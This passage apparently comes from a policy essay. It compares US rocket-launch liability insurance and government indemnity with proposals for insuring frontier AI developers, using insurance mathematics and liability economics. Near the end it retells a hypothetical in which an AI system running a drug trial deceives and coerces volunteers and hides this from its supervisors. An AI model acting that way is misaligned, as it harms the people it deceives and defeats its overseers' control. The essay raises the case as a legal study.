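|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined activity | One flight | Driving in a known service area | Conversations for one business | Almost any task, for anyone |
| Map of who is exposed | People under or near the flight path | People on and near the roads served | Mostly the business's customers | None for the worst harms |
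| Failure probabilities | Failure rates of vehicle parts, plus flight history | Crash records, but little on fleet-wide faults | Tests and complaints, until the next update | Very little on catastrophic failures |
| Bounded damage | Reach of debris and explosions | Number of cars and people nearby | Often, if the business limits what the agent can do | No obvious limit |

The driverless fleet is the closest match. Its operator knows where the cars go, and ordinary crashes are easier to estimate than rocket accidents because they happen often enough to measure their rate. But all the cars may run the same software, so one fault could cause many crashes. Suppose a faulty update reaches 2,000 cars and one in every 100 causes a casualty before the operator can stop them. Using the FAA's values, those 20 casualties would come to $75 million. If one car in ten causes a casualty, the figure is $750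 million. An official and the operator could disagree about which fraction is realistic, but both would know the number of cars.

A business can set many of the limits on a customer-service agent itself. Suppose an airline's agent invents a refund policy and promises $200 to each of 10,000 customers before anyone notices. If courts hold the airline to every promise, it owes $2 million. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented refund policy from 2022 as an example of the milder early incidents, in contrast to the wrongful death suits of 2025. An agent that gives advice about medicines or handles private data could do damage that a refund limit would not contain.

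Insurers also face the problem that many of their customers may use the same underlying model. If 500 businesses each lost $2 million from one fault in that model, their combined loss would be $1 billion. Trout and colleagues report that more than 80 percent of deployments depend on three model providers.

A frontier model does worst on all four requirements. An official would first have to decide whether the activity was training the model, releasing it or a year of use by millions of people. *Dark Speculation* (2025), which combines written scenarios with insurance mathematics, uses the example of an AI system that helps someone make and use a biological weapon. In that case, the probability depends on the person's intentions and skill as well as on the model. A disease has no equivalent of a debris field, so the official could not count the people at risk on a map.

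The speed of AI progress makes these estimates harder. Trout and colleagues write that the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If a regulator took 90 days over each estimate, as the FAA is allowed to, most of those four months would pass before it finished.

### Attempts to put numbers on AI losses

Research on pricing AI risk has grown quickly in 2025 and 2026, mostly for insurance. It has made more progress on ordinary losses than on catastrophes.

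Trout and colleagues, who include people from insurers, AI companies and universities, calculate an expected loss by multiplying severity, probability and usage. If a typical error costs $5,000, one task in 10,000 goes wrong and a business runs a million tasks a year, the expected annual loss is $500,000. Because past claims quickly go out of date, they suggest using a system's scores on performance tests instead of a claims history. This method would help an insurer set a premium, but an expected loss is an average, and the MPL concerns an event so rare that it barely affects the average.

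*Underwriting the Agent Economy* therefore also calls for AI catastrophe models, the kind of tool GAO criticised the FAA in 2012 for lacking. Its worst-case economic scenario begins with about $100 billion of direct damage and ends with several trillion dollars of lost output, as insurers withdraw and the economy slows. For biological weapons, the collapse of critical infrastructure or loss of control over an AI system, it recommends special arrangements outside ordinary insurance.

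Some researchers use past incidents to set the scale of their estimates. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) prices risk from detailed records of what AI agents do. Its example of a small loss is the court sanctions against lawyers who filed invented citations in a case against the airline Avianca. Its example for the upper end is the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost more than $460 million when its automated system sent erroneous orders. Knight is a sensible reference point for a single company's loss, but its system was conventional trading software, and one event isn't enough to estimate how likely a larger one is. The paper leaves system-wide shocks to a separate public or pooled layer.

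Other work has to assume the size of the catastrophe. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates firms that adopt AI with insurance. The premium in the simulation has components for expected losses, losses under stress and the insurer's expenses. When an incident passes a set level of severity, the model multiplies the loss by 12. To account for this, the insurer raises the relevant part of its price by a factor of

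1 + (12 × 0.13) = 2.56

where 0.13 is the share of the extra loss that goes into the price. The simulation tries a range of values for several other assumptions but keeps the multiplier of 12 fixed. It is useful for studying how insurance might affect adoption, but it provides no evidence that a catastrophic AI loss would be 12 times larger than an ordinary one.

Insurers already have a calculation very similar to the FAA's, which they call probable maximum loss. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026) applies it to companies that sell AI services by subscription and points out that the mathematics is well developed, including methods for modelling many losses that become extreme at the same time. But there have been too few AI catastrophes to show how strongly such losses are correlated, so an analyst has to borrow data from cloud outages, attacks on software suppliers or faulty model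 updates.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) is more pessimistic about insuring against the failure of a model that many companies share. It tests that risk against insurers' traditional conditions. Failures occur at random times, as insurers want, and the providers' public incident reports give some idea of how often. But a failure would cause losses at all the insured companies at once, and the total has no clear maximum because the number of companies keeps growing. Customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the combined loss.

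### How much the shape of the curve matters

*Dark Speculation* shows what an official would have to specify. It uses a standard insurance model in which the total loss over a period is

L = Z₁ + Z₂ + … + Z_N

N is the random number of harmful events, and each Z is the size of one loss. To use the model, the analyst must know how the size of a loss varies once an event has happened. *Dark Speculation* treats this as a precondition, but it is the hardest thing to find out about frontier AI.

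Suppose, using invented numbers, that the chance of a serious event in a given year is one in 100 and the average loss from such an event is $1 billion, ignoring the small chance of two events in the same year. To find the loss with a one-in-ten-million chance of being exceeded, the analyst must also choose a probability curve for the size of the loss, and the result depends heavily on that choice.

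One choice is the exponential curve, which *Dark Speculation* gives as a simple case. Very large losses become rare quickly:

0.01 × e^(−m) = 0.0000001, so m ≈ 11.5, or $11.5 billion

Another choice is a Pareto curve, which insurers often use for disasters because it allows for a few enormous losses. With an exponent of 1.5 and the same $1 billion average, the smallest loss is a third of a billion dollars:

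0.01 × (0.333 ÷ m)^1.5 = 0.0000001, so m ≈ 718, or $718 billion

The two analysts agree on how often events happen and on the average loss, but their estimates differ by a factor of about 62. Decades of ordinary claims might not show which is right, because the curves differ most for events that almost never happen. The FAA faces some of the same uncertainty about rare launch accidents, but its estimates cannot vary as widely because a rocket carries a known amount of fuel and can hit only a limited number of people.

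### Whether rough estimates would be good enough

A supporter of the launch model could fairly reply that the FAA's figures were rough too. Officials tripled a typical jury award in 1988 and never updated the figure. They chose the threshold because it gave a usable result. No large accident has tested the estimates, yet companies have bought insurance and launched rockets for more than three decades. Congress need not demand more precise estimates for AI than it accepted for rockets.

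This suggests that an estimate can be useful without being accurate. In GAO's 2012 interviews, experts disagreed about whether anyone could credibly model the damage from a launch. One thought that nobody had built such models because the government had promised to cover large losses, and that private insurers might have developed them if they had been responsible for those losses. AI insurers might do the same if they had enough money at stake. By the same reasoning, an early government promise to cover AI developers' large losses could remove the incentive to find out how large those losses might be.

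The reply is weaker on the size of the errors. Doubling the FAA's casualty value doubles the estimate, and the known requirements for launches run from about $10 million to $500 million. Engineers can test parts of the calculation separately by counting engine failures, studying debris from past accidents and checking how many people live near a launch site. An official estimating the worst loss from a frontier model could test few parts of the calculation, and a reasonable change in one assumption could add hundreds of billions of dollars. The absence of large launch claims does not show whether the FAA's estimates are good, because it would be expected either way.

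Congress could avoid the problem by choosing an amount, as it did when it set the $500 million ceiling that now applies to Starship. Nuclear plants likewise carry $500 million of private insurance without a separate forecast for each site. A law could require every frontier developer to carry the same amount of insurance, and victims would have a fund of that size whether or not anyone could calculate an MPL. But the government's promise to pay losses above that amount would be much harder to defend. For launches, the FAA can at least tell Congress that it aims for a one-in-ten-million chance that losses will exceed its estimate. If Congress chose an amount for AI, it would not know whether to expect losses above it once in a century or every few years.

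## Why the government shares the risk

If a company can pay for the harm it causes, taxpayers have no obvious reason to pay instead. Supporters of the launch scheme have offered three reasons: treaties already make the United States liable for damage abroad, insurers sell too little cover, and foreign governments protect their own launch companies. In *More than a Wing and a Prayer*, Brennan, Kousky and Macauley (2009) add a fourth, which they did not find in the legislative record: the government helps run launches and so helps determine how dangerous they are. Only the shortage of insurance clearly applies to AI developers too, though the richest developers could cover all but the very largest losses themselves.

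### Treaties on damage from space

Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, a country is liable to other countries for damage that its space objects cause, including objects that private companies launch from its territory. The Liability Convention of 1972 requires the launching country to pay for damage that a rocket or satellite causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight, whether or not anyone was careless, and sets no maximum. The injured country presents its claim through diplomats, and its citizens do not have to go to court first.

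Canada made the best-known claim under these treaties. In January 1978 Cosmos 954, a Soviet surveillance satellite with a nuclear reactor, fell out of orbit and scattered radioactive debris across northern Canada. Canadian and American teams spent months searching for the pieces, at a cost to Canada of almost C$14 million. Canada claimed about C$6 million of this from the Soviet Union, which paid C$3 million in 1981 without admitting liability.

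An American launch could lead to a similar claim. Rockets from Florida pass over Africa, and some from California pass over southern Argentina and Chile, according to Brennan and colleagues. If debris from a private rocket hit a Chilean town, Chile could send its claim to the US government, which would then have to deal with the company. The Congressional Research Service cites these treaty duties as one reason for the 1988 law.

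The treaties are a good reason to make launch companies buy insurance, which also protects the government, but a weaker reason for the government to promise its own money. The Liability Convention does not cover a launching country's own citizens, so American victims in Florida would have no claim under it, yet section 50915 applies to their claims too. And if the government had to compensate Chile for a private company's accident, it could require the company to repay the full amount.

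AI developers do not put the United States in the same position. The best-known AI treaty, which the Council of Europe opened for signature in 2024, requires governments to manage risks to human rights and provide remedies, but it does not make them pay for damage that private developers cause abroad. If criminals used an American model to shut down hospitals in Canada, the general rules of international law would require Canada to show that the US government had itself failed in some duty, for instance by knowingly letting the criminals operate from its territory. If countries ever agreed on a Liability Convention for AI, Congress would have the same reason to require insurance from developers as it had with launch companies.

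A supporter could argue from politics instead of law that voters expect the government to help after a disaster, whoever caused it. Brennan and colleagues expect Congress to pay after a launch accident for this reason, and Trout and colleagues call the government society's insurer of last resort. They are probably right, but disaster relief goes to the victims and leaves the government free to pursue the company for the cost, whereas under an indemnity the government pays the company's debt.

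### How much launch insurance companies can buy

Insurers and brokers told GAO in 2012 that the market would usually cover up to about $500 million of third-party claims per launch. One thought $1 billion might be possible, but a broker said no launch company had ever tried to buy more than $500 million. The usual maximum had not changed when GAO checked again for its 2014 testimony to Congress.

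The market for launch liability insurance is small. Only a few insurers sell it, and each takes a share of the risk on a launch. Two brokers put worldwide premiums at about $25 million a year, so a single $500 million payout would have used up 20 years of premiums. By 2012, insurers had paid no claims on American commercial launches, although they had paid some small claims for military and NASA failures. A failed Air Force launch in 2006 did about $30 million of property damage.

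People in the industry disagreed about how a large loss would affect the market for launch liability insurance. Some insurers and brokers expected prices to jump and the available cover to fall, perhaps below what the FAA requires. One risk expert thought higher prices would attract new insurers and eventually increase the available cover. If cover became scarce, the FAA could require no more than the market offered at reasonable cost, and the government's tier would start at a lower level of losses.

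These figures would justify a government tier that starts at $500 million. The actual tier starts where the required insurance ends, at an average of $99 million in 2012 and $82 million in the 2014 update. For a typical launch, the government promised to cover about $400 million of losses that private insurers were willing to cover. At the usual price of 1 percent of the coverage, the extra insurance would have cost a company about $4 million per launch.

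The insurance shortage was more serious in 1988. Brennan and colleagues write that launch failures between 1983 and 1985, and then the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, destroyed several commercial satellites. Insurers paid out far more than they had expected, and some stopped insuring satellites. At the same time, liability insurance of all kinds had become expensive and hard to find. Congress knew that insurance markets go through cycles, and it set the indemnity to expire after five years to check whether companies still needed it. Congress has kept renewing it, as it has with federal support for nuclear and terrorism insurance.

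It's also hard to explain why launch companies value the indemnity so much. If the chance that losses exceed the required insurance is at most one in ten million, and the government pays up to $1.5 billion, the promise is worth very little:

$1.5 billion ÷ 10,000,000 = $150 per launch

With the government's tier at about $4.0 billion in 2026, the figure is $400. Brennan and colleagues suggest that companies may be extremely averse to ruinous losses, or may believe that the true risk is far higher than the FAA's estimate. The second explanation is plausible because the launch record is far too short to check such a small probability. Insurers also tend to charge more when they cannot estimate a risk. The expected cost of the government's promise to taxpayers is almost nothing if the FAA is right, but it could be far higher than the official probability implies if the companies are right.

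### How much AI insurance companies can buy

AI insurance is at a much earlier stage. Most businesses that use AI have what insurers call silent cover, meaning their ordinary policies don't mention AI and so might pay for the harm it does. Trout and colleagues estimate that more than 90 percent of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026.

Insurers have begun to exclude AI from their coverage. The Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard policy wording for American insurers, published clauses that took effect in January 2026. They let an insurer exclude generative AI from commercial general liability policies, the standard cover for injuries and property damage that a business causes to others. W.R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance filed exclusions of their own. State regulators have approved more than 80 percent of such exclusions.

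A few insurers now sell cover specifically for AI. Testudo, for example, has introduced a policy for businesses that use generative AI, according to S&P Global. The new policies cover problems such as invented answers and leaked data, with limits of up to $50 million. Trout and colleagues think the largest business users need 10 to 100 times as much. They also advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses that start with a fault in a model that many customers share. This exclusion protects insurers but leaves the most dangerous losses with the businesses and, if they sue successfully, with the developer.

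AI developers have found it hard to buy enough insurance. Carrier Management (2025) relayed a Financial Times report that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks through the broker Aon. Another person told the newspaper the real figure was much lower, but everyone agreed it fell far short of the claims OpenAI might face. Aon's head of cyber risk said the insurance industry lacked enough capacity to cover model providers. OpenAI had considered setting aside investors' money or creating a captive, an insurance company that a business owns to insure itself. Semafor's *Insurers grapple with covering AI claims* (2025) reported that Anthropic was also considering using investors' money to settle lawsuits.

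A year later, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to disclose its risks to investors. It told them that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan's *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). It also told them that the entire insurance industry might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a severe AI incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Companies have a legal incentive to list every risk in such a document, so the disclosure doesn't measure the insurance market, but it does agree with what the insurance brokers were saying.

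The shortage is real, but it may not last. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, says that insurance against cyberattacks took about 20 years to mature. Trout and colleagues are more hopeful and think businesses that use AI agents could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers share data and agree on standards. Several of them, including the lead author, work for a company that insures AI and would benefit if this happened.

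They estimate that private insurers could, with some strain, cover catastrophes costing up to the low tens of billions of dollars, and that governments would have to provide most of the cover for anything much larger. That would be an argument for a government tier that starts at tens of billions of dollars, but not for one that starts at $100 million or $500 million, as it does in launch law.

### Foreign competitors

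American launch companies have long argued that they need the indemnity because their foreign competitors get better coverage from their own governments. China, France and Russia each promise unlimited coverage for claims above a fixed amount, which GAO listed for each country in 2012.

| Country | Government pays claims above | Limit on government payment |
|---|---|---|
| China | $100 million | None |
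| France | €60 million (about $75 million in 2012) | None |
| Russia, Start rockets | $80 million | None |
| Russia, Soyuz and Proton rockets | $300 million | None |
| United States | Required insurance (about $99 million on average in 2012) | $1.5 billion plus inflation |

The foreign figures come from studies published in 2002 and 2006, so they may no longer be correct.

When Congress renewed the indemnity in 2004, a lobbyist for the Aerospace Industries Association said that the launch industry "would probably wither" without some form of risk sharing. The head of the launch company Sea Launch said there was no alternative, according to Satellite News' *Launch Indemnification Extended Another Five Years*. Both men represented companies that benefited from the indemnity.

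GAO later asked launch companies and their customers what would happen if the indemnity ended. The launch companies said they would buy more insurance and raise their prices. Their suppliers might charge more too, because victims could sue anyone whose equipment contributed to an accident. Satellite owners could face lawsuits for the same reason, and several said they might choose a foreign rocket. But GAO could not tell how much prices would rise or how many customers would leave, and it concluded that the effect on competition was unknown.

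Price was probably a bigger problem for American companies than liability. Two customers told GAO that a launch costing about $120 million in the United States would cost $80 million to $100 million in France and $40 million to $60 million in China. Buying an extra $400 million of insurance for $4 million would have added about 3 percent to the American price. Insurance for the rest of the government's tier might have cost much more, if insurers had been willing to sell it.

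The industry's history also makes the indemnity look less important. From 2002 to 2011, American companies made about 17 percent of the world's commercial launches, and in 2011 they made none. In 2024 they conducted 154 launches, nearly 60 percent of all launches worldwide, according to the Congressional Research Service. The figures are not quite comparable, because the later one includes other countries' government launches, but the recovery is obvious. The same indemnity was in force throughout, so it cannot explain why American companies fell behind or why they recovered. Cheaper, reusable rockets better explain the recovery.

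Supporters of an indemnity for AI developers would need evidence that a foreign government had promised to pay its own developers' liabilities, and that customers or investors were moving abroad as a result. People in AI policy often warn about losing to China, but they are usually talking about chips, energy and regulation. An American court can also hold a foreign developer liable for harm in the United States, so a company that moved abroad could still be liable to its American victims.

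### A young industry and a rich one

Congress treated commercial launches in 1988 as a new industry that needed help to get started. That description no longer fits SpaceX, which conducts about five of every six American launches and made 165 in 2025, according to the Miami Herald. SpaceX can also bear some large losses without insurance, since it does not usually insure its own satellites, payloads or rockets, as Moneywise reported from the documents for its share sale. The indemnity may still matter to a small company preparing its first rocket.

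Launching rockets is a modest business. SpaceX took in only about $4.1 billion from launches in 2025 and lost money on them, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX’s Money-Losing Rockets Are Biggest Asset in AI Dream* (2026). The whole company, which now includes the AI developer xAI, had revenue of $18.67 billion and a net loss of $4.9 billion, according to Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026). Section 50915 covers only the company's rockets, not its AI business.

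*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That is about four times what SpaceX earned from launches in all of 2025. Citing Anthropic's October filing, Mowshowitz also reports that the company had raised $141 billion and still had $131 billion.

The table shows how much that money would cover, assuming that Anthropic had $300 million of insurance (the disputed figure for OpenAI) and that the insurer paid in full.

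| Successful claims | Insurance pays | Anthropic owes | Share of its $131 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $300 million | $700 million | 0.5 percent |
| $6 billion | $300 million | $5.7 billion | 4 percent |
| $100 billion | $300 million | $99.7 billion | 76 percent |
| $1 trillion | $300 million | $999.7 billion | 763 percent |

Anthropic could pay for a $6 billion accident without government help, even though a loss that size would exhaust both the insurance and the government's tier for a typical launch. The company has already shown that it can pay more than insurers might cover by agreeing in 2025 to settle a copyright lawsuit by authors for $1.5 billion, five times the insurance cover reported for OpenAI.

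However, a developer may not have the money when victims need it. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments to pay for computing power at roughly $800 billion, about six times its cash. If revenue fell short and a catastrophe followed, victims would compete with the company's suppliers and lenders for whatever was left. A small developer might have very little from the start. Congress could deal with both problems without using taxpayers' money by making developers set money aside or buy insurance.

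The need to attract investment, which helped to justify the nuclear cap, is also a weaker argument for an AI cap, because unlimited liability has not kept money out of the industry. Investors gave Anthropic $141 billion without a liability cap or a government indemnity. They may have ignored the risk of a catastrophe, or accepted it because shareholders can lose no more than they invest.

### When an indemnity is efficient

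Brennan and colleagues make a better economic case for the launch indemnity than its lobbyists did. When they wrote in 2009, most American commercial launches took place at two Air Force sites. A company built the rocket, but Air Force officers controlled the flight and could blow the rocket up if it strayed. The officers could wait too long and let debris hit a town, or act too soon and destroy a good rocket and an expensive satellite. The damage therefore depended on the government's decisions as well as the company's.

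Their model has two parties, the launch company and the government. Each decides how much to spend on care without first seeing what the other does. The company spends c_L, the government spends c_G, and x is the damage to third parties, which is smaller on average when either one spends more. The best result for society is the lowest total of

expected x + c_L + c_G

The model assumes that both parties care only about average costs, not about the risk of a very bad outcome. It also assumes that the more careful one party is, the less the other's precautions achieve. It leaves out the top tier because losses that large are very unlikely and would probably bankrupt the company anyway.

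Let M be the required insurance. Under launch law, the company and its insurer pay for damage up to M, and the government pays for damage above it:

company's cost = expected damage up to M + c_L

government's cost = expected damage above M + c_G

Neither party pays for all the damage, so each may spend too little on preventing it. Suppose, for example, that M is $100 million, and the company could pay $300,000 for an inspection that lowers the chance of a $1 billion accident by one in 1,000. The inspection would save $1 million on average, so it is worth doing. But the government would pay for $900 million of the damage, so the company's side would save only $100,000 on average. That is less than the inspection costs, so the company would skip it.

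The government has the opposite problem. Suppose it could spend $200,000 on extra safety staff who would lower the chance of a $50 million accident by one percentage point. This would save $500,000 on average, but all of the savings would go to the company and its insurer, so a government that looked only at its own costs would not hire the staff.

The paper's formula for the company differs slightly because it leaves out the M that the company's side still has to pay when damage exceeds M. It therefore overstates how much the indemnity weakens the company's incentive to take care. Even with that amount included, the company spends too little on care, as long as more care would reduce the average damage above M.

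Brennan and colleagues find that a different kind of indemnity would be efficient. The government would pay every third-party claim, even the smallest, if the company had taken the right amount of care, and the company would pay everything if it had not. A company would then pay for the inspection to avoid a possible $1 billion bill, and the government would hire the safety staff because it would pay for any remaining accidents. Launch law is much more lenient about large losses, because a careless company can still receive government money unless it committed wilful misconduct.

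The proposal works only if someone can judge accurately, after an accident, whether the company was careful enough. It would also encourage too many launches, because a careful company would pay nothing for the risk that remained. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They add that the government may not act like a party spending its own money, because taxpayers would pay, not the Air Force officers who decide whether to destroy a rocket. Those officers might be careful anyway, for fear of a public outcry.

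The case for the indemnity depends on the government's part in the launch, so Brennan and colleagues argue against extending the indemnity to launches that companies carry out themselves from commercial sites. SpaceX now launches Starship from its own site in Texas, and the indemnity applies there too.

### The same model with AI developers

The government has no comparable part in running most AI models. A developer trains its model, tests it and decides when to release it, and no officer stands by to shut the model down. Without the government's contribution, the total that society wants to minimise is just

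expected x + c_L

A developer that has to pay for all the damage bears this full cost, so in the example it would spend $300,000 on the inspection to save $1 million. If Congress promised to cover everything above $100 million, the inspection would save the developer only $100,000, and the developer would skip it. In this version of the model, the indemnity adds nothing useful if the developer can pay for the damage. If the developer cannot pay, the indemnity would help compensate victims but still would not give the developer a reason to pay for the inspection.

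Leaving out the top tier also matters more for AI. The two invented loss curves for a frontier model both have an average loss of $1 billion per event. With an insured amount of $100 million and a government tier of $4.0 billion, the top tier starts at $4.1 billion. A model that ignores the top tier would omit about 2 percent of the expected loss if losses follow the exponential curve, and about 19 percent if they follow the Pareto curve.

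The assumption that precautions are substitutes may also fail for AI. In the launch model, a company might become more careful to make up for a careless government. With AI, each side's precautions may make the other's more useful. Good developer records help government investigators trace a dangerous use of a model, and those records are more useful if someone investigates. In that case, if one side cut back, the other would have less reason to continue, and the indemnity could weaken both.

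The original argument fits AI best where the government affects the danger. If the military used a model in a weapon and overrode the developer's restrictions, the government would have helped to cause any accident. The damage from a terrorist attack with a biological weapon would depend partly on whether the developer's safeguards stopped the attacker from getting help from the model, and partly on how well the government controlled dangerous materials, detected the outbreak and supplied vaccines. Brennan and colleagues suggest that the government might fully indemnify companies for terrorism losses if they met agreed security standards. The same reasoning could support an indemnity for developers that met a strict standard for preventing biological misuse, if investigators could tell afterwards whether they had met it. It would not support one for an ordinary fault that only the developer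 could have found.

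## What limited liability does to safety

Standard economics predicts that a company will be less careful when someone else will pay for its largest accidents. The argument for treating AI developers like launch companies assumes that they will stay just as careful, and the usual defenses of that assumption are only partly convincing. Launch law addresses the problem by requiring a company to pass a safety review before it can fly. Federal law requires no such review for AI models, so a government promise to pay for AI accidents would weaken developers' incentives to be careful without the safeguard that launch law provides.

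### A $4 million precaution

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they cannot pay what a court orders. In *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986), the Harvard economist Steven Shavell showed that such people have less reason to be careful. Someone with $30,000 loses the same amount whether they cause $30,000 or $100,000 of damage, so the additional $70,000 of damage gives them no further reason to take care.

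In a simple version of the model, a company spends x on care. The chance of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, and an accident causes harm h. Society does best if the company minimises

x + p(x) × h

But a company that can lose at most y, where y is less than h, will minimise

x + p(x) × y

The company pays the full cost of each precaution but gets only part of the benefit, so it spends too little on safety. This is true whether y, the most the company can be made to pay, is everything it owns or a cap set by Congress.

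Suppose an AI developer could spend $4 million on extra testing that would cut the chance of a $10 billion accident from 0.2 percent to 0.1 percent.

Value to society: 0.001 × $10 billion = $10 million

Value to a company that pays at most $500 million: 0.001 × $500 million = $0.5 million

The testing is well worth its cost, but the company would skip it. It would pay for the testing only if an accident could cost it at least $4 billion.

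The limit also affects whether the company releases the model at all. Without the testing, the release causes $20 million of harm on average, of which the company expects to pay $1 million. If the release would earn the company $10 million and benefit nobody else, the company would go ahead even though society would lose $10 million on balance. Even with the testing, harm and testing together would cost $14 million, which is more than the release would earn.

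These figures assume strict liability. Under negligence, a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing, so the testing would remove its liability instead of halving the chance of it. The company would then pay for the testing if an accident could cost it more than $2 billion, compared with $4 billion under strict liability. Shavell finds the same pattern generally, though it depends on courts knowing which precautions were reasonable. A company that can lose only $500 million would skip the testing under either rule.

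Copying launch law would weaken incentives less than a cap would, at least for a rich company. The table is based on strict liability and three assumptions: the developer has $500 million of insurance, the insurer adjusts its price to the risk, and Congress pays all of a $4.0 billion government tier.

| Arrangement | Company and insurer pay after a $10 billion accident | Value of the testing to them | Worth $4 million to them? |
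|---|---|---|---|
| Full liability, company can pay | $10 billion | $10 million | Yes |
| Launch law, company can pay | $6 billion | $6 million | Yes |
| Launch law, company has only $300 million beyond its insurance | $800 million | $0.8 million | No |
| Cap at $500 million | $500 million | $0.5 million | No |

Under launch law, the rich company still pays for the testing because it would owe the $5.5 billion above the government's tier. The incentive to test is weakest for losses that end near the top of that tier. If the accident would cost $4.5 billion, the testing would be worth $4.5 million to society but only $0.5 million to the company and its insurer, however rich the company was. The government doesn't pay for wilful misconduct, but that exclusion would probably not help, since skipping an optional test rarely counts as wilful misconduct.

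### Bankruptcy, insurers and reputation

Bankruptcy already limits what a small company pays, so a $500 million cap would not change the incentives of a start-up with $500 million in assets. But Anthropic could pay for all the damage from the $10 billion accident, so without a cap it would have good reason to pay for the testing. A cap would therefore weaken incentives most for the developers best able to pay.

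Even Anthropic could not pay for a trillion-dollar catastrophe, which is a reason to supplement liability rather than reduce it further. Shavell considers compulsory insurance, minimum asset requirements, safety regulation and criminal penalties, and finds drawbacks in each. A minimum asset requirement, for example, shuts out small companies that could pay for the harm they cause on average.

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout 2024) argues that since governments will help after a major disaster, an explicit promise of help that companies pay a fee for might be better for safety than an unspoken one they get for free. But the fee has to depend on the risk. Nuclear operators paid indemnity fees based on each plant's maximum power output, so they could not lower the fee by running the plant more safely. Launch companies pay no fee for the government's promise.

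Trout proposes a compulsory federal indemnity for developers of the largest models, with a fee for each training run. Experts, including the developers, would estimate the risks in a regular survey and earn more for answers that proved more common than respondents had predicted, a method meant to reward honesty. If the government covered everything above $500 million in the $10 billion example, a fee equal to its expected cost would be $19 million without the testing and $9.5 million with it. The saving would more than pay for the testing. But the fee would fall this far only if the experts knew that the testing had halved the risk, and they may not know.

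Insurers have their own reasons to demand precautions. In *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, Shavell (2005) describes a person with $100,000 in assets who might cause $1 million of harm. Without insurance, lowering the chance of an accident by 0.1 percentage points saves that person $100 on average. With $500,000 of insurance, the same improvement would cut the premium by $500 if the insurer could observe it.

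Insurance makes people less careful when the insurer cannot see how careful they are. Shavell's 1986 article describes an electric utility worth $200 million that must buy a $1 billion policy for its nuclear plant. If the insurer cannot tell how well the utility trains its operators, the utility gains little from training them better. Without the policy, it would at least have its own $200 million at risk. An AI insurer could check that a developer had hired outside testers, but would find it much harder to judge whether managers took the results seriously.

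Some insurers do influence safety. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* cites research that describes cyber insurers as regulators in practice, because they turn disputed risks into conditions for getting a policy. Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, expects insurers to play a similar role in AI but does not think they can fully replace regulation.

Even a perfectly informed insurer gains only from preventing losses it might have to pay. In the example, an insurer with $500 million at stake would gain $0.5 million from the testing, so it would not offer a $4 million discount for it. To justify that discount, it would need to have sold $4 billion of cover, more than 13 times the disputed $300 million reported for OpenAI. Insurers can therefore do a lot to prevent ordinary AI losses, but they have little reason to pay to prevent the catastrophes that a government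 would cover.

Reputation could matter more. If an accident would cost the company $3.5 billion in lost business besides the $500 million it pays victims, the testing becomes worth $4 million to it. Anthropic took in $3.5 billion in revenue about every 19 days in the third quarter of 2026, so a large developer could easily have that much business to lose. The Supreme Court made a similar point about nuclear plants when it upheld their liability cap.

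Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, thinks reputation can also raise standards across the industry. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) describes asking new employees to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice had attracted them to Anthropic. He writes that after a few had done so, the other companies became much more interested in that practice. Anthropic has also taken costly precautions that no law required. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to improve security and alignment.

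This is evidence that a company can care about more than its legal bills, but it comes from a chief executive describing his own company. Reputation is also a weak incentive when outsiders never learn about a failure or cannot tell which company caused it. Once an accident is large enough to destroy a company, making it ten times worse adds nothing to the company's loss. Amodei asks for legislation in the same essay rather than relying on reputation alone.

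### Punitive damages for near misses

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, wants liability to cover the risk of catastrophes too large for companies to pay for. After such a disaster, a court's award would bankrupt the developer, or there might be no working courts to make one. *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil 2024) therefore proposes that courts charge developers for catastrophic risk after smaller accidents that could easily have been much worse.

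Weil imagines an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. When it struggles to recruit volunteers honestly, it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. The drug injures 100 people, causing each $100,000 of harm. A court finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe that would cause $1 trillion of harm on average.

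Ordinary damages: 100 × $100,000 = $10 million

Punitive damages: 0.002 × $1 trillion = $2 billion

Each victim would receive $20 million in punitive damages in addition to the $100,000. Developers who expected such awards would have to account for the catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happened. A $500 million cap would defeat this purpose because it would cut the total award by three-quarters.

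Weil combines this with strict liability. *Your AI Breaks It?* compares frontier AI with blasting and keeping a pet tiger, to which the law already applies that standard. Developers would also have to carry more insurance as their models' dangerous capabilities increased. A developer could deploy a model only if an insurer agreed to cover it or investors put up enough money instead.

The proposal faces considerable legal obstacles. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct. Weil acknowledges in a summary of the proposal, *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, that courts have no precedent for basing the amount on harm that never happened. The punitive award in the clinical trial is 200 times the ordinary damages, but the Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional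 due process. Weil thinks legislation is a more likely route than courts changing their minds.

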